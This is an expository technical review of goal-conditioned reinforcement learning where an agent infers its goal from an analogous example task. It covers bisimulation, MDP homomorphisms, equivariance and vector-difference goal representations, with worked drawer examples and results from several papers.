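# Giving an agent a goal by analogy: learning from example tasks when the intended goal cannot be shown

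## What does it mean to give an agent a goal by analogy?

Giving an agent a goal by analogy means showing it how a similar task began and ended elsewhere, and leaving it to work out the matching end for its current situation. An agent here is a robot or program that chooses actions to achieve something. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has learned to dice carrots and now faces a radish. Nobody has a picture of that radish diced, so a person refers the agent back to the carrot: "Do the same thing to the radish that you did to the carrot."

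The vegetables are only an illustration (the experiments used drawers and buttons in a simulator), but they show what is odd about the problem. The agent already knows how to cut but lacks a description of the result. A diced radish differs from a diced carrot in colour, size and where the pieces lie, so an agent that tried to match the carrot picture exactly would try to reproduce the carrot's colour as well. It has to infer from the example that the radish should be diced, and ignore the details specific to the carrot.

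### What the person has to supply

The usual way to tell a learning agent what to achieve is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. For the radish, somebody has to write code that recognises when it is properly diced. The simplest reward function gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. According to *TaRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning rewards from a robot's sense of touch, such success-or-failure signals provide too little supervision, so engineers resort to laborious hand-made additions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that an agent can exploit a reward function in ways its designer never wanted.

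There is also a limit in principle to what a reward function can express if it depends only on the most recent experience. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recount a 2021 theorem that in any finite decision problem, an agent's possible ways of behaving can be sorted into good and bad so that no such function ranks all the good ones above all the bad.

A goal image replaces the rule with a picture of the finished scene. This saves programming, but somebody needs a finished scene to photograph. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) call access to a goal image a "strong prior assumption" and point out that a picture from one environment is hard to reuse in another. A photograph also specifies irrelevant details, such as the lighting and background. Their robot worked from hand-drawn sketches of the desired scene instead. With visual distractors present,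 people rated its results 1.63 times as high for spatial alignment, and 1.5 times as high for semantic alignment, as those of a robot that followed photographs. But whoever draws the sketch must still know where everything should end up. A picture can also leave out part of the goal. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposed challenge for robots that put rooms in order, notes that a photograph of a closed cupboard does not show what belongs on the shelves.

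A demonstration of the intended task shows the agent both the goal and how to reach it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends demonstration when doing the job is easier or safer than encoding it in a cost function. But a person has to do the job in the agent's own setting, often using the agent's own arm. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares guiding the arm by hand, by joystick and by hand gestures, with eight people teaching three manipulation tasks. It covers workload and teaching errors as well as how often the replayed motion succeeded, which gives some idea of how demanding a demonstration is for the teacher. For a one-off job, such as dicing a particular radish, a demonstration defeats the purpose because the teacher has to finish the job to demonstrate it.

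An example pair requires much less of the person. It consists of the start and end of an analogous task, and it can come from any setting where someone has done such a task. The person does not need to know what the end looks like in the agent's setting or be able to bring it about. The agent has to work this out instead. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) notes that with indirect goal descriptions in general, the agent cannot work straight towards a goal state because it first has to find out what a valid one looks like. The person also vouches that the two tasks are analogous in a sense the agent will share, which is easy to overlook.

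### The decision problem

All this work uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from reward. A state describes the situation at one moment. An action is what the agent can do in one step, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. For a robot with a camera, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues use a stack of images as the state. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a description of the goal as input, so one policy can serve many goals. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traces such policies back to work by Kaelbling in 1993.

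Hansen-Estruch and colleagues model the setting as a goal-conditioned Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, G, R, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and G is the set of states that can serve as goals. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a, g) is 1 if the action takes the agent to the goal g and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives nothing on most steps.

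The last symbol, γ, is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent waits for it. The value of a state is the discounted reward an agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. In *Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives the reward only once, when it reaches the goal. If chance plays no part, a goal n steps away then has the value γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a goal six steps away has a value of about 0.53, so the agent maximizes value by reaching the goal as quickly as possible.

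Most of the work on goals by analogy uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and makes no new trials. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues used a record of 50,000 single steps, collected with a deliberately noisy expert that reached its goal in roughly 80% of its attempts. They chose the offline setting to separate the difficulty of exploring from the difficulty of representing goals. However, offline learning is prone to distribution shift. The policy may come to favour actions that the record hardly covers, and the agent cannot correct the mistake by trying them.

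With these pieces the problem takes a few lines to state. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues call a pair (s, g), a starting state together with a goal state, a *task*. During training the policy sees complete tasks from the record, goals included. The test then runs like this:

1. The experimenter picks two analogous tasks, (s, g) and (s_a, g_a).
2. The agent starts in s and receives the example pair (s_a, g_a). It never sees g, the intended goal.
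3. The agent acts until the attempt ends.
4. The experimenter compares the state it reached with g.

The fourth step needs someone who knows the intended goal, g. In an experiment, the people who built the test set know the answer to every item, so the success rate measures agreement with their idea of the analogy. In a kitchen, the intended goal may exist only as someone's reaction to the radish once the agent has finished with it.

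### Two drawers

A drawer is easier to describe with numbers than the carrot. The handle's position is a number along a line. The first drawer has its base, the handle's position when the drawer is shut, at 0.2 and a travel of 0.3. In the example pair, the handle moves from 0.2 to 0.5. The agent then faces a second drawer, of another colour, with its base at 0.6 and the same travel, and must work out where the handle should go.

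Copying the end state gives 0.5. That is impossible: the second handle can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, and 0.5 is behind the closed position. No sequence of actions reaches it, so under the sparse reward this goal has a value of zero whatever the agent does. Carrying over the change gives a sensible answer. The handle moved by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the agent should pull the second drawer out to 0.9. (Pulling "by 0.3" and pulling "all the way" agree here only because the two drawers have the same travel.)

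A wrong goal is harder to notice when it is possible to reach. If the second base were at 0.3 instead, the handle could reach 0.5, and an agent that copied the end state would leave the drawer two thirds open with no sign of an error.

The subtraction looks trivial because the example has already reduced each scene to one number. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a system that does much the same with richer scenes. It watches a single demonstration, notes which properties of which objects differ between the start and the end, and includes those differences in its definition of the goal. In a new environment, it plans actions that produce the goal. Such a system needs the right list of objects and properties. A camera supplies only pixels, and between two photographs of a drawer, the robot's arm and the shadows have moved too. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues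 proposed goal-conditioned bisimulation (GCB), a method that learns from recorded behaviour which pairs of images show the same task, so nobody has to write the list.

### A wrong goal, or the right goal missed

An agent can fail at the second drawer in two ways. It might wrongly conclude that the handle belongs at 0.8 and place it there exactly, or it might correctly conclude that the handle belongs at 0.9 and then lose its grip at 0.8. Both attempts end in the same state, but the first agent needs to understand the example better, while the second needs better control of its arm. Occasionally the two errors cancel, and an agent that aims for 0.8 overshoots to 0.9 and is scored a success even though it misread the example.

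One way to distinguish misreading the goal from executing it poorly is to run the agent again with an image of the intended goal. On a simulated task with a button and two drawers, GCB succeeded in 44.0% of attempts when Hansen-Estruch and colleagues gave it the true goal image, and in 40.3% when they gave it an example pair. The standard errors over five training runs are 2.6 and 4.1 percentage points, so the difference could easily be noise. Since the agent failed 56% of the time even with the goal image, poor execution probably accounts for most of its failures with the example pair too. An exact split isn't possible, because the policy receives the goal in a different encoded form in each condition, and an agent can also misread a goal image.

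*Encore* (2026), on a system that writes and checks programs for robot manipulation, instead removes information from the demonstrations. On 12 tasks, the agent received three full demonstrations, the same three as still images without positions, gripper readings or actions, or no demonstrations. The still images show what to achieve but very little about how. For pressing buttons by number, they helped as much as the full demonstrations, so the agent had been missing the goal. On six tasks that need precise contact, the success rate was zero in every condition, which suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out the tasks.

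### From borrowed plans to borrowed goals

The idea that a machine could reuse experience by analogy is about forty years older than these experiments. Carbonell (1982), in *Learning by Analogy*, a technical report that became a book chapter in 1983, started from means-ends analysis, a planning method that repeatedly picks an action to reduce the difference between the current state and the desired one. Such planners began nearly every problem from scratch. Carbonell proposed searching memory for a solved problem with a similar start, end and constraints, then editing the old plan until it fitted, with edits such as inserting or deleting steps and swapping one object for another. In one example, John needs to get from Pittsburgh to New York, but every flight is full and he has never taken an intercity train. He recalls how he takes a flight and substitutes the station for the airport and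 the train ticket for the plane ticket.

John knows throughout that he wants to be in New York. Carbonell's method takes the final state of the new problem as part of its input and uses it to find the right memory. In another example, a monkey watches an experimenter pick up a box, place it under a hook in the ceiling, climb up and hang some bananas there. The monkey also knows its goal, which is to get the bananas. It borrows the experimenter's way of reaching the hook, but not the experimenter's goal of hanging the bananas.

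Hansen-Estruch and colleagues reversed this approach, so that the agent already has the skill and takes its goal from example tasks. They cite Carbonell as an early source. They also cite 2013 work on word representations, which produced analogies between countries and capitals by adding and subtracting the lists of numbers that stand for words, and later robotics research that applied similar arithmetic to grasping and composing plans.

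Researchers still build on the 2022 formulation. Kim and colleagues describe it as the closest work to their own method, which measures how many steps apart states are and does not match rewards. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) uses it to learn movements that carry over from one maze layout to another, but compares actions where the original compares rewards. Both methods still compare pairs of a start and a goal, but they define similarity between pairs differently from the original and from each other.

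## What must the representation ignore, and what must it carry over?

An agent that infers its goal from an example computes a function G(s, e) of its current state s and the example pair e = (s_a, g_a). The output is the state the agent should aim for. In the two-drawer case, s is the second drawer shut with its handle at 0.6, e shows the first drawer's handle moving from 0.2 to 0.5, and a good G outputs a handle position of 0.9.

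We can test G by changing one input and seeing how the output responds. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Tangri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines two standard terms for describing the response of any function f. The function is invariant under a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, and equivariant if the output undergoes the same transformation as the input. Goal inference needs both properties, but for different inputs.

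### Two requirements

Let U be a change to the example's setting that has no bearing on the task, such as repainting the first drawer. It affects the start and the end alike, so U·e means (U·s_a, U·g_a). The inferred goal should stay the same:

G(s, U·e) = G(s, e)

Let T be a change to the agent's own setting that affects where things belong, such as moving the second drawer along the wall. The inferred goal should move with it:

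G(T·s, e) = T·G(s, e)

Adding the example's handle movement to the current handle position satisfies both. If someone repaints the first drawer green, its handle still moves by 0.3 and the answer is still 0.9. If someone shifts the second drawer by 0.1, its handle starts at 0.7 and the answer becomes 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, so the answer also shifts by 0.1.

The same feature can fall under either requirement. If the first drawer is shifted by 0.1, its handle then goes from 0.3 to 0.6, but the answer for the second drawer should not change. So the agent has to ignore position in the example but take it into account in its own setting.

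A rule can meet one requirement and still be wrong. A rule that always gives the answer 0.9 is invariant to changes in the example, but it is wrong as soon as the second drawer moves. A rule that adds the example's *final* handle position, instead of its movement, to the second drawer's current position is equivariant, because shifting the second drawer by 0.1 shifts the answer by 0.1. But the answer is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is further than the handle can go, and it changes whenever someone moves the example drawer.

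Even the two together are not enough, since the rule "leave everything as it is", G(s, e) = s, satisfies both. To exclude it, we can demand that the example, applied to its own start, gives its own end: G(s_a, e) = g_a. Combined with equivariance, this settles the answer wherever some T turns the example's start into the agent's state. If s = T·s_a, then

G(s, e) = G(T·s_a, e) = T·G(s_a, e) = T·g_a

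For the drawers, T is a repaint plus a shift of 0.4, so T·g_a puts the handle at 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. An agent that has T can therefore compute its goal. The hard part is deciding which transformations to allow and finding the right one among them.

### Too much invariance deletes the goal

Suppose the example shows somebody painting a white drawer red while the handle stays at 0.2. A representation that discards colour encodes the start and end states identically, so the agent would conclude that it should leave its own drawer alone. No later stage can recover the missing colour. But if the example shows somebody opening a drawer, the agent should discard colour.

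Hansen-Estruch and colleagues point out that in goal-conditioned problems, relevance depends on the goal as well as on the current state. An agent can always ignore parts of the scene that it can't control, but it can't tell in advance which other parts will be relevant. Some earlier methods train a network on altered copies of each image so that it learns to ignore the alterations. If those include changes of colour, the network will ignore colour in every task, even painting, where colour matters.

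They instead describe a task by what changes between its start and its goal. The description therefore omits colour when the task is to open a drawer, but includes it when the task is to paint one. The state itself can include colour in both cases.

In the simulated workspaces, the colour of the drawers and the distractor objects (up to four, from a set of 84 shapes) vary at random. These are changes of type U. The drawers' position and orientation also vary, and for the agent's own drawers these are changes of type T. None of the tasks involves painting, so the experiments don't show whether the method would keep colour when it matters. They do include a milder case of the same problem. In the setting with a button and two drawers, the top drawer's position is the goal in some tasks but a background detail in those where the agent has to press the button.

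A representation that records only what changes can also miss information the agent needs. If the example scene has a red drawer and a blue one and the person opens the red one, no colour changes, but the agent may need colour to know which of its own drawers to open.

### Matching what actions do

Two settings can also differ in what an action does. Suppose the first drawer slides out towards the east and the second towards the north. Pushing the handle east opens the first drawer and does nothing to the second. The two settings are still analogous, but only if the agent treats "east" at the first drawer as the counterpart of "north" at the second.

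An MDP homomorphism makes this precise. It is a map from a full decision problem to a smaller one that preserves rewards and dynamics. In 2003, Ravindran and Barto, in *Relativized Options*, defined it in terms of two kinds of map and two conditions:

1. A state map f sends each state s of the full problem to a state f(s) of the small one. Usually several states share an image, and the small problem loses whatever distinguished them.
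2. For each state s, an action map α_s sends the actions available in s to the actions available in f(s). Because the map depends on s, the same action can get different labels in different states.
3. Rewards agree: R′(f(s), α_s(a)) = R(s, a), where R′ is the reward in the small problem.
4. Dynamics agree: P′(f(s′) | f(s), α_s(a)) is the sum of P(s″ | s, a) over all states s″ with the same image as s′. In other words, the chance of reaching a merged state equals the total chance of reaching any of the states that went into it.

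Every state and action in the small problem must also be the image of something in the full problem.

For the drawers, the small problem can be a single drawer that faces no particular way. Its state is how many notches it is open, from 0 to 3, and its actions are "out", "in" and "nothing". The state map keeps the number of notches and drops the direction, colour and base. The action map labels a push east as "out" at the first drawer and a push north as "out" at the second. When the drawer is one notch open, either push opens it to two, as "out" does in the small problem. If the goal is a fully open drawer, the rewards also match.

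Without this relabelling, the match fails. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) uses this to distinguish homomorphisms from classical bisimulation, which requires every concrete action to have the same effect in both states.

In the terms of *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, a push east and a push north play the same functional role in different states. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' exact definition also compares tasks under identical actions, but the distance they use in training compares each task under the action the policy would choose in that task.

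Sometimes a task can be simplified only if its actions can be relabelled. In *SMDP Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto describe a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, with the goal in one corner. Going east from a square has the same effect as going north from its mirror image, so the two squares can merge. If the action labels have to stay fixed, the grid cannot be simplified.

A solution to the small problem also gives a solution to the full one, by a step called lifting. In state s, the agent looks up f(s), lets the small problem's policy π′ choose an action a′ there, and performs an action that carries the label a′. If several do, it chooses among them with equal probability:

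π(a | s) = π′(a′ | f(s)) / (number of actions in s with the label a′)

"Out" becomes a push east at the first drawer and a push north at the second. "Nothing" becomes a push north or south at the first drawer, with its probability split equally between the two. An optimal policy for the small problem remains optimal when lifted to the full problem. This follows from an equality that Lee, Kim and Han (2026) state in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, that an action in the full problem has the same optimal value as its image in the small one.

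A goal can be transferred in the same way. The example ends with the first drawer open by three notches, so f(g_a) = 3, and the agent looks for a state of its own drawer that f also maps to 3. The state map f leaves out the direction, colour and base, which are restored when the agent returns to its own setting.

The reward condition also keeps the representation from discarding information the goal depends on. Suppose the task is to make a drawer red. The agent can brush on red paint or wait, and it earns a reward of 1 if the drawer is red after the step. At a white drawer only brushing earns 1, but at a red drawer both actions do. No relabelling of the actions makes these rewards match, so a homomorphism for the painting task can't merge white drawers with red ones, though one for the opening task can.

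### Relativised options

An option is an action that lasts several steps, with its own policy and its own rule for when to stop. Ravindran and Barto call an option relativised if it has no absolute frame of reference, so the same option can be used in many places. They tested the idea in a simulated building with five similar rooms, where the agent had to fetch an object from each room and leave. The building as a whole has no useful homomorphism, but each room maps onto the same model room. The model's "east" becomes west in room 3 and north in room 5.

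The agent did not know which way each room was turned. It had eight candidate transformations, made up of reflections and quarter turns, and gave each an initial probability of 1/8. After every step, it used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities based on how well each candidate predicted what had just happened. In room 5, the correct quarter turn reached a probability of 1.0 by the tenth update. Over 100 runs, Ravindran and Barto found no significant difference in learning time between this agent and one that knew the transformations beforehand.

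This agent found its T, but it could try things out in the new room, and somebody had given it a short list that contained the right answer. An agent with one example pair and a fixed record has neither advantage.

A second test, a game with four rooms, had no exact matches. Even under the best candidate, a step that actually happened could be impossible in the model room, and one such step would have set that candidate's probability to zero permanently. To prevent this, every step was given a probability of at least 0.01. The agent then improved faster at first than one that learned a separate option for each room, but its final performance was worse.

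In *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) learn relativised options from a fixed record, without the list of candidates. They train two policies. The high-level policy uses the current state and the distant goal to pick an option, and the low-level policy turns that option into movements. An earlier method, HIQL, has the same two levels but learns its options from values, so it groups together waypoints (intermediate targets) that are about equally far away, even though they may need opposite movements. The new method, ARLi, learns the options together with the low-level policy, so it groups cases that call for similar movements. "Go to the corner straight ahead" can then be a single option for any corner.

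A variant, ARLe, has translation invariance built in because its low-level value function takes as input only the displacement w − s from the state s to the waypoint w.

Wibault and colleagues ran both on 15 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning, with states given as numbers and not as images. The tasks include steering simulated bodies through mazes, moving cubes and solving puzzles. The comparison methods were three versions of HIQL and one method without levels. These are success rates in per cent for five of the tasks, and the mean over all 15:

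| Task | Best comparison method | ARLi | ARLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 22 | 49 | 38 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 49 | 78 | 88 |
| Two cubes | 50 | 53 | 67 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 100 | 86 | 44 |
| Point in a giant maze | 55 | 48 | 16 |
| Mean over 15 tasks | 19 | 34 | 28 |

The improvement is large on average but uneven. All of these agents received the true goal, so the results support reusing movements across places but do not show whether an agent could infer a goal this way. ARLe did poorly with the point in the maze, where its assumption that shifts are a symmetry does not hold because of the walls. As Wibault and colleagues note, a state and a waypoint on opposite sides of a wall can have the same displacement as a pair in open space but very different values.

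### Symmetries built in and symmetries learned

A designer who knows the right transformations can build them into the network. Tangri and colleagues do this for robot arms working on a table, where turning the whole scene about the vertical axis should make no difference. They assume that probabilities and rewards stay the same when the state, action and goal all turn together, and prove that the best policy then satisfies

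π*(T·s, T·g) = T·π*(s, g)

*SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the corresponding result without goals, and points out that such symmetric problems are a special case of MDP homomorphisms.

This equation assumes that the agent already has its goal, but it combines neatly with goal inference. If G is equivariant too, then

π*(T·s, G(T·s, e)) = π*(T·s, T·G(s, e)) = T·π*(s, G(s, e))

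So when the agent's table turns, its inferred goal and its movements turn with it, and it needs no practice at the new angle.

Tangri and colleagues use networks that respect eight evenly spaced rotations. The designer has to specify how a rotation acts on every input and output. In one of their simulators, an arm command has five numbers. A rotation changes the two horizontal coordinates but not the height, the gripper's angle or its open-or-shut setting. Once this is specified, the agent has less to learn. According to *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025), the difficulty of simple tabular problems is then measured by the number of orbits rather than the number of state-action pairs. An orbit is a set of pairs that the symmetry turns into one another. With eight rotations, an orbit contains at most eight pairs, so there are at most eight times fewer orbits than pairs.

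Assuming a symmetry causes errors wherever the symmetry is false. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, give the example of a rotated movement that runs into an obstacle. Such an error spreads to other states because the agent estimates the value of each state from the values of the states that follow. If the largest one-step error is δ, the optimal values can be off by as much as δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.99 that limit is 100δ, though the actual error may be much smaller.

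To address this, Chang and colleagues train two predictors of what happens next, one that has to respect the symmetry and one that doesn't. Where the two disagree strongly, the agent switches to a part of its network without the symmetry. The researchers report that this beat both strict symmetry and looser versions of it in grid worlds, locomotion and manipulation. The designer still has to name the symmetry, but the agent learns where it holds from data.

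Learning the symmetry itself is harder. *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) proved that finding the symmetries of a given decision problem is as hard as checking whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. No known method for this is guaranteed to be fast in all cases, although existing programs do well on average. The result also assumes a complete description of the problem, which an agent with a record of camera images doesn't have.

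In practice, a learned match is approximate. Ravindran and Barto extended their framework to inexact matches in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, and Lee and colleagues restate a bound on how much value an agent can lose by acting on such a match. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 20 times the largest mismatch in rewards plus 90 times the largest mismatch in transition probabilities. No value can exceed 10 under these conditions, so a transition mismatch of just over 0.11 makes the bound uninformative, although the match may still work well.

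A method that learns its matches needs a criterion for when two cases count as the same, such as equal rewards or similar movements, and a record with enough variety to apply it, but it doesn't need a list of transformations. If the record has no north-facing drawers, the method has little basis for matching one when it meets it, whereas a network with built-in quarter turns can handle that drawer immediately, provided the symmetry holds. The criterion also affects the result. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) reports that the invariances a network learns from a task depend on what it is trained to optimise. Both approaches still have the problem with colour. A designer who builds in invariance to colour rules out painting from the start, and a learned representation may well drop colour too if nobody in the record paints anything.

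## Can a goal be stored as the difference between two vectors?

Subtraction solved the two-drawer problem only because each scene was already a single number. To use it on camera images, several methods first pass each image through an encoder, a network that turns a state s into a shorter list of numbers, the vector ψ(s). Ideally, the difference ψ(g) − ψ(s) then describes the task of getting from s to g. An agent in state s that receives the example pair (s_a, g_a) can add the example's difference to its own vector:

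ψ(g) ≈ ψ(s) + ψ(g_a) − ψ(s_a)

The result is a vector, so the agent also needs either a second network to turn it back into an image or a policy that can act on the vector directly.

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, the handle's position and the drawer's colour, with 0 for white and 1 for red. The example drawer is white and goes from (0.2, 0) to (0.5, 0), a difference of (0.3, 0). The agent's drawer is red and shut, at (0.6, 1). Adding the difference gives (0.9, 1), which represents a red drawer pulled fully open.

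Like adding the handle's movement, this meets the requirements for goal inference set out earlier. It also works for painting. If the example shows somebody painting a white drawer red, the difference is (0, 1), so the encoder doesn't need to determine in advance whether colour matters.

Storing a goal as a difference depends on the same change producing the same difference wherever it happens. Suppose one drawer slides east and another slides north. If the encoder records where the handle is in the room, opening the first drawer gives a difference of "0.3 to the east", and adding that to the second drawer's handle position gives a spot beside the drawer. The encoder would have to record how far open each drawer is instead.

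### Words, pictures and grasped objects

The idea began in psychology in 1973, when Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people treat concepts as points in a space and relations as the differences between those points (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, 2017). The idea became widely known forty years later through word embeddings, which are vectors that a network learns from large amounts of text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the standard example, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies closest to the vector for "queen", although nobody had trained the network to do this.

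In *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained a network directly to complete image analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. Given images a, b and c, it had to draw the image d that is to c as b is to a. It encoded each image with a function f, computed f(b) − f(a) + f(c), and decoded the result into a picture. Training reduced the pixel error between this picture and the correct one.

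Adding the difference vector worked reasonably well for moving or scaling simple coloured shapes, but not for rotating them. When Reed and colleagues applied the same rotation four times, the error rose from 8.4 after the first step to 21.5 after the fourth. A constant nonzero vector can't represent a quarter turn, because four quarter turns return a shape to its original orientation. If each turn added the same vector r, then 4r would have to be zero, and so would r. The same is true of any change that returns to its starting point when repeated.

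In a second version, another network computed the vector to add from both the example's difference and the vector of the image to be changed. Its error rose only from 2.0 to 2.9. But the difference alone no longer determined what to add, because the same example could give a different vector for each new image.

*Grasp2Vec* (Jang, Devin and colleagues, 2018) applied the arithmetic to robots. A robot arm photographed a bin, picked out an object, photographed the bin again, and held the object up to the camera. Training moved the difference between the two bin vectors closer to the vector of the held object and further from those of other objects. The robot could produce as many examples as needed without human labels. Jang and colleagues trained the model on 437,000 real grasps, then used the difference between two bin vectors to look up the most similar picture of a held object. The picture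 showed the right object 89% of the time for familiar objects and 88% for new ones.

They then used these vectors to compute the reward for a simulated arm, which was given a picture of an object and had to fetch it. The arm earned more reward the closer the vector of the object it grasped was to the vector of the object in the picture. It fetched the right object in 80.1% of attempts for familiar objects and 53.9% for new ones, compared with 18.3% and 21.9% for an arm that grabbed any object regardless of the picture.

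Jang and colleagues also averaged the vectors of two objects and counted a grasp of either as a success. The arm succeeded 51.9% of the time with familiar objects and 42.9% with new ones. An arm that grabs blindly should get one of two requested objects about twice as often as a single one, or roughly 37% of the time with familiar objects and 44% with new ones. On that estimate, averaging helped with familiar objects and made no difference with new ones. Jang and colleagues take their results as evidence that the vectors add meaningfully, but this comparison weakens that evidence.

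### What the difference form forces

Write d(s, g) for ψ(g) − ψ(s). Whatever the encoder, three equations follow:

- Successive tasks add up: d(s, m) + d(m, g) = d(s, g), because ψ(m) cancels.
- The reverse task is the exact negative: d(g, s) = −d(s, g).
- A finished task is zero: d(g, g) = 0.

Conversely, additivity implies the difference form. Suppose a network assigns a vector d(s, g) to every pair of states, and we require only that successive tasks add up, so that d(s, m) + d(m, g) = d(s, g). Setting all three states equal gives d(s, s) + d(s, s) = d(s, s), so d(s, s) is zero. Setting g equal to s then gives d(s, m) = −d(m, s). If we pick any reference state o and define ψ(x) as d(o, x), then d(s, g) = d(s, o) + d(o, g) = ψ(g) − ψ(s). A designer who requires additivity therefore gets all the properties of the difference form, including some that may be unwelcome.

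Storing a goal as a difference works well for opening and closing a drawer. Opening changes the handle's position by +0.3 and closing changes it by −0.3, so flipping the sign turns an example of one into an example of the other. When the handle reaches its target of 0.9, the remaining difference is zero and the agent can stop.

But suppose the second drawer is already open by 0.1, with its handle at 0.7. Adding 0.3 gives 1.0, which is past the end of the rail. The person presumably wanted the drawer fully open, which now takes a movement of only 0.2. Closing a drawer has the same problem, because the difference is −0.1, −0.2 or −0.3 depending on where the handle starts. A difference records how far to move, not where to end up, so it works best when the example and the agent start from corresponding positions.

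Cutting is harder to represent as a difference between vectors because it can't be undone. Let c be the vector for a diced carrot minus the vector for a whole one. Then −c represents putting the carrot back together, which no sequence of actions can do. Since c and −c are equally long, the length of a difference can't in general measure how much work a task needs or whether it is possible. The policy has to learn these things from somewhere else. Grasp2Vec avoids a related problem by keeping every number in an object's vector at zero or above, so that one object can't be the inverse of another.

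The sum of two subtask vectors is the same in either order, so whether a policy can learn the right order depends on why that order is required. For example, an agent physically can't put a cup in a shut drawer without opening it first, and a policy that sees the shut drawer can learn to start by opening it.

Suppose the subtasks are painting a drawer and sticking a label on it. If the paint comes second, it covers the label. If painting always adds a vector p and labelling always adds a vector l, both orders lead to the same encoding, ψ(s) + p + l, so the encoder can't distinguish a visible label from a covered one. If it does distinguish them, at least one subtask's vector must depend on whether the other subtask has already been done. An example of painting a bare drawer then may not give the right vector for painting a labelled one.

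### Compositional plan vectors

Devin, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Plan Arithmetic*, built these properties into a policy for one-shot imitation. The agent sees one reference example of a task and then has to do the same task in a different layout. It uses only the first and last states of the reference, so the reference serves as an example pair.

An encoder g_φ (a function, unrelated to the goal state g) takes two states and outputs a *compositional plan vector* for what happened between them. At time t the policy receives the current state o_t together with the difference

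g_φ(o_0^ref, o_T^ref) − g_φ(o_0, o_t)

The first term describes the whole reference task and the second describes what the agent has done so far, so the difference should describe what is left to do. In the drawer example, the reference is a movement of 0.3, so an agent that has pulled its handle from 0.6 to 0.7 has 0.2 left to go.

If the plan vectors add up exactly, g_φ(s, g) equals ψ(g) − ψ(s) for some ψ, and the policy's input becomes

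[ψ(o_0) + ψ(o_T^ref) − ψ(o_0^ref)] − ψ(o_t)

The part in brackets is the goal inferred by analogy. So the policy acts on the difference between that goal and the current state, although it never computes the goal as a separate step.

Devin and colleagues trained the encoder and policy together to predict an expert's actions. They also tested two additional losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. Both have the form

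max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

which is zero once the vector a is closer to p than to n by at least 1. In the *homomorphism loss*, a is the sum of the plan vectors for two parts of a demonstration, p is the vector for the whole demonstration, and n comes from a different one. This encourages additivity without demanding it exactly. It also only uses states in the order in which the demonstration reached them, so it doesn't directly teach the encoder anything about reversed tasks. In the *pair loss*, a is the plan vector of a demonstration, p is that of its reference, and n is that of another reference. This pulls two performances of the same task together even when the scenes look different.

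The main experiment used a top-down grid world inspired by Minecraft, in which the agent could chop trees, break rocks, build houses, make bread and eat it. The agent trained on 40,000 pairs of demonstrations. Both demonstrations in a pair showed the same task, which consisted of two to four of these skills, but they were not labeled with the skills they contained. In the test, the agent succeeded if it performed the same skills on the same types of object as in the reference.

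Devin and colleagues tested the agent in two ways. They gave it references with up to 16 skills, and they added the plan vectors of two references and asked for both tasks. It had never trained on such sums. The comparison methods were a plain network that took all the images at once, TECNet, an earlier method whose policy receives a fixed vector for the reference, and a similar fixed-vector network with both additional losses. These are mean success rates in per cent over three training runs:

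| Method | 4 skills | 8 skills | 16 skills | 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 4 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 29 | 9 | 7 | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| TECNet | 49 | 17 | 7 | 59 | 43 | 29 |
| Fixed vector, both losses | 61 | 28 | 13 | 60 | 47 | 23 |
| Plan vectors, no additional loss | 51 | 19 | 9 | 31 | 30 | 5 |
| Plan vectors, pair loss | 68 | 44 | 31 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Plan vectors, homomorphism loss | 63 | 35 | 27 | 71 | 60 | 26 |
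| Plan vectors, both losses | 73 | 40 | 28 | 76 | 64 | 30 |

The full method did best at adding short tasks, and it still succeeded in 40% of attempts when the references were twice as long as any in training. At 4 + 4, it no longer led TECNet, and the standard deviations were 10 and 23 points.

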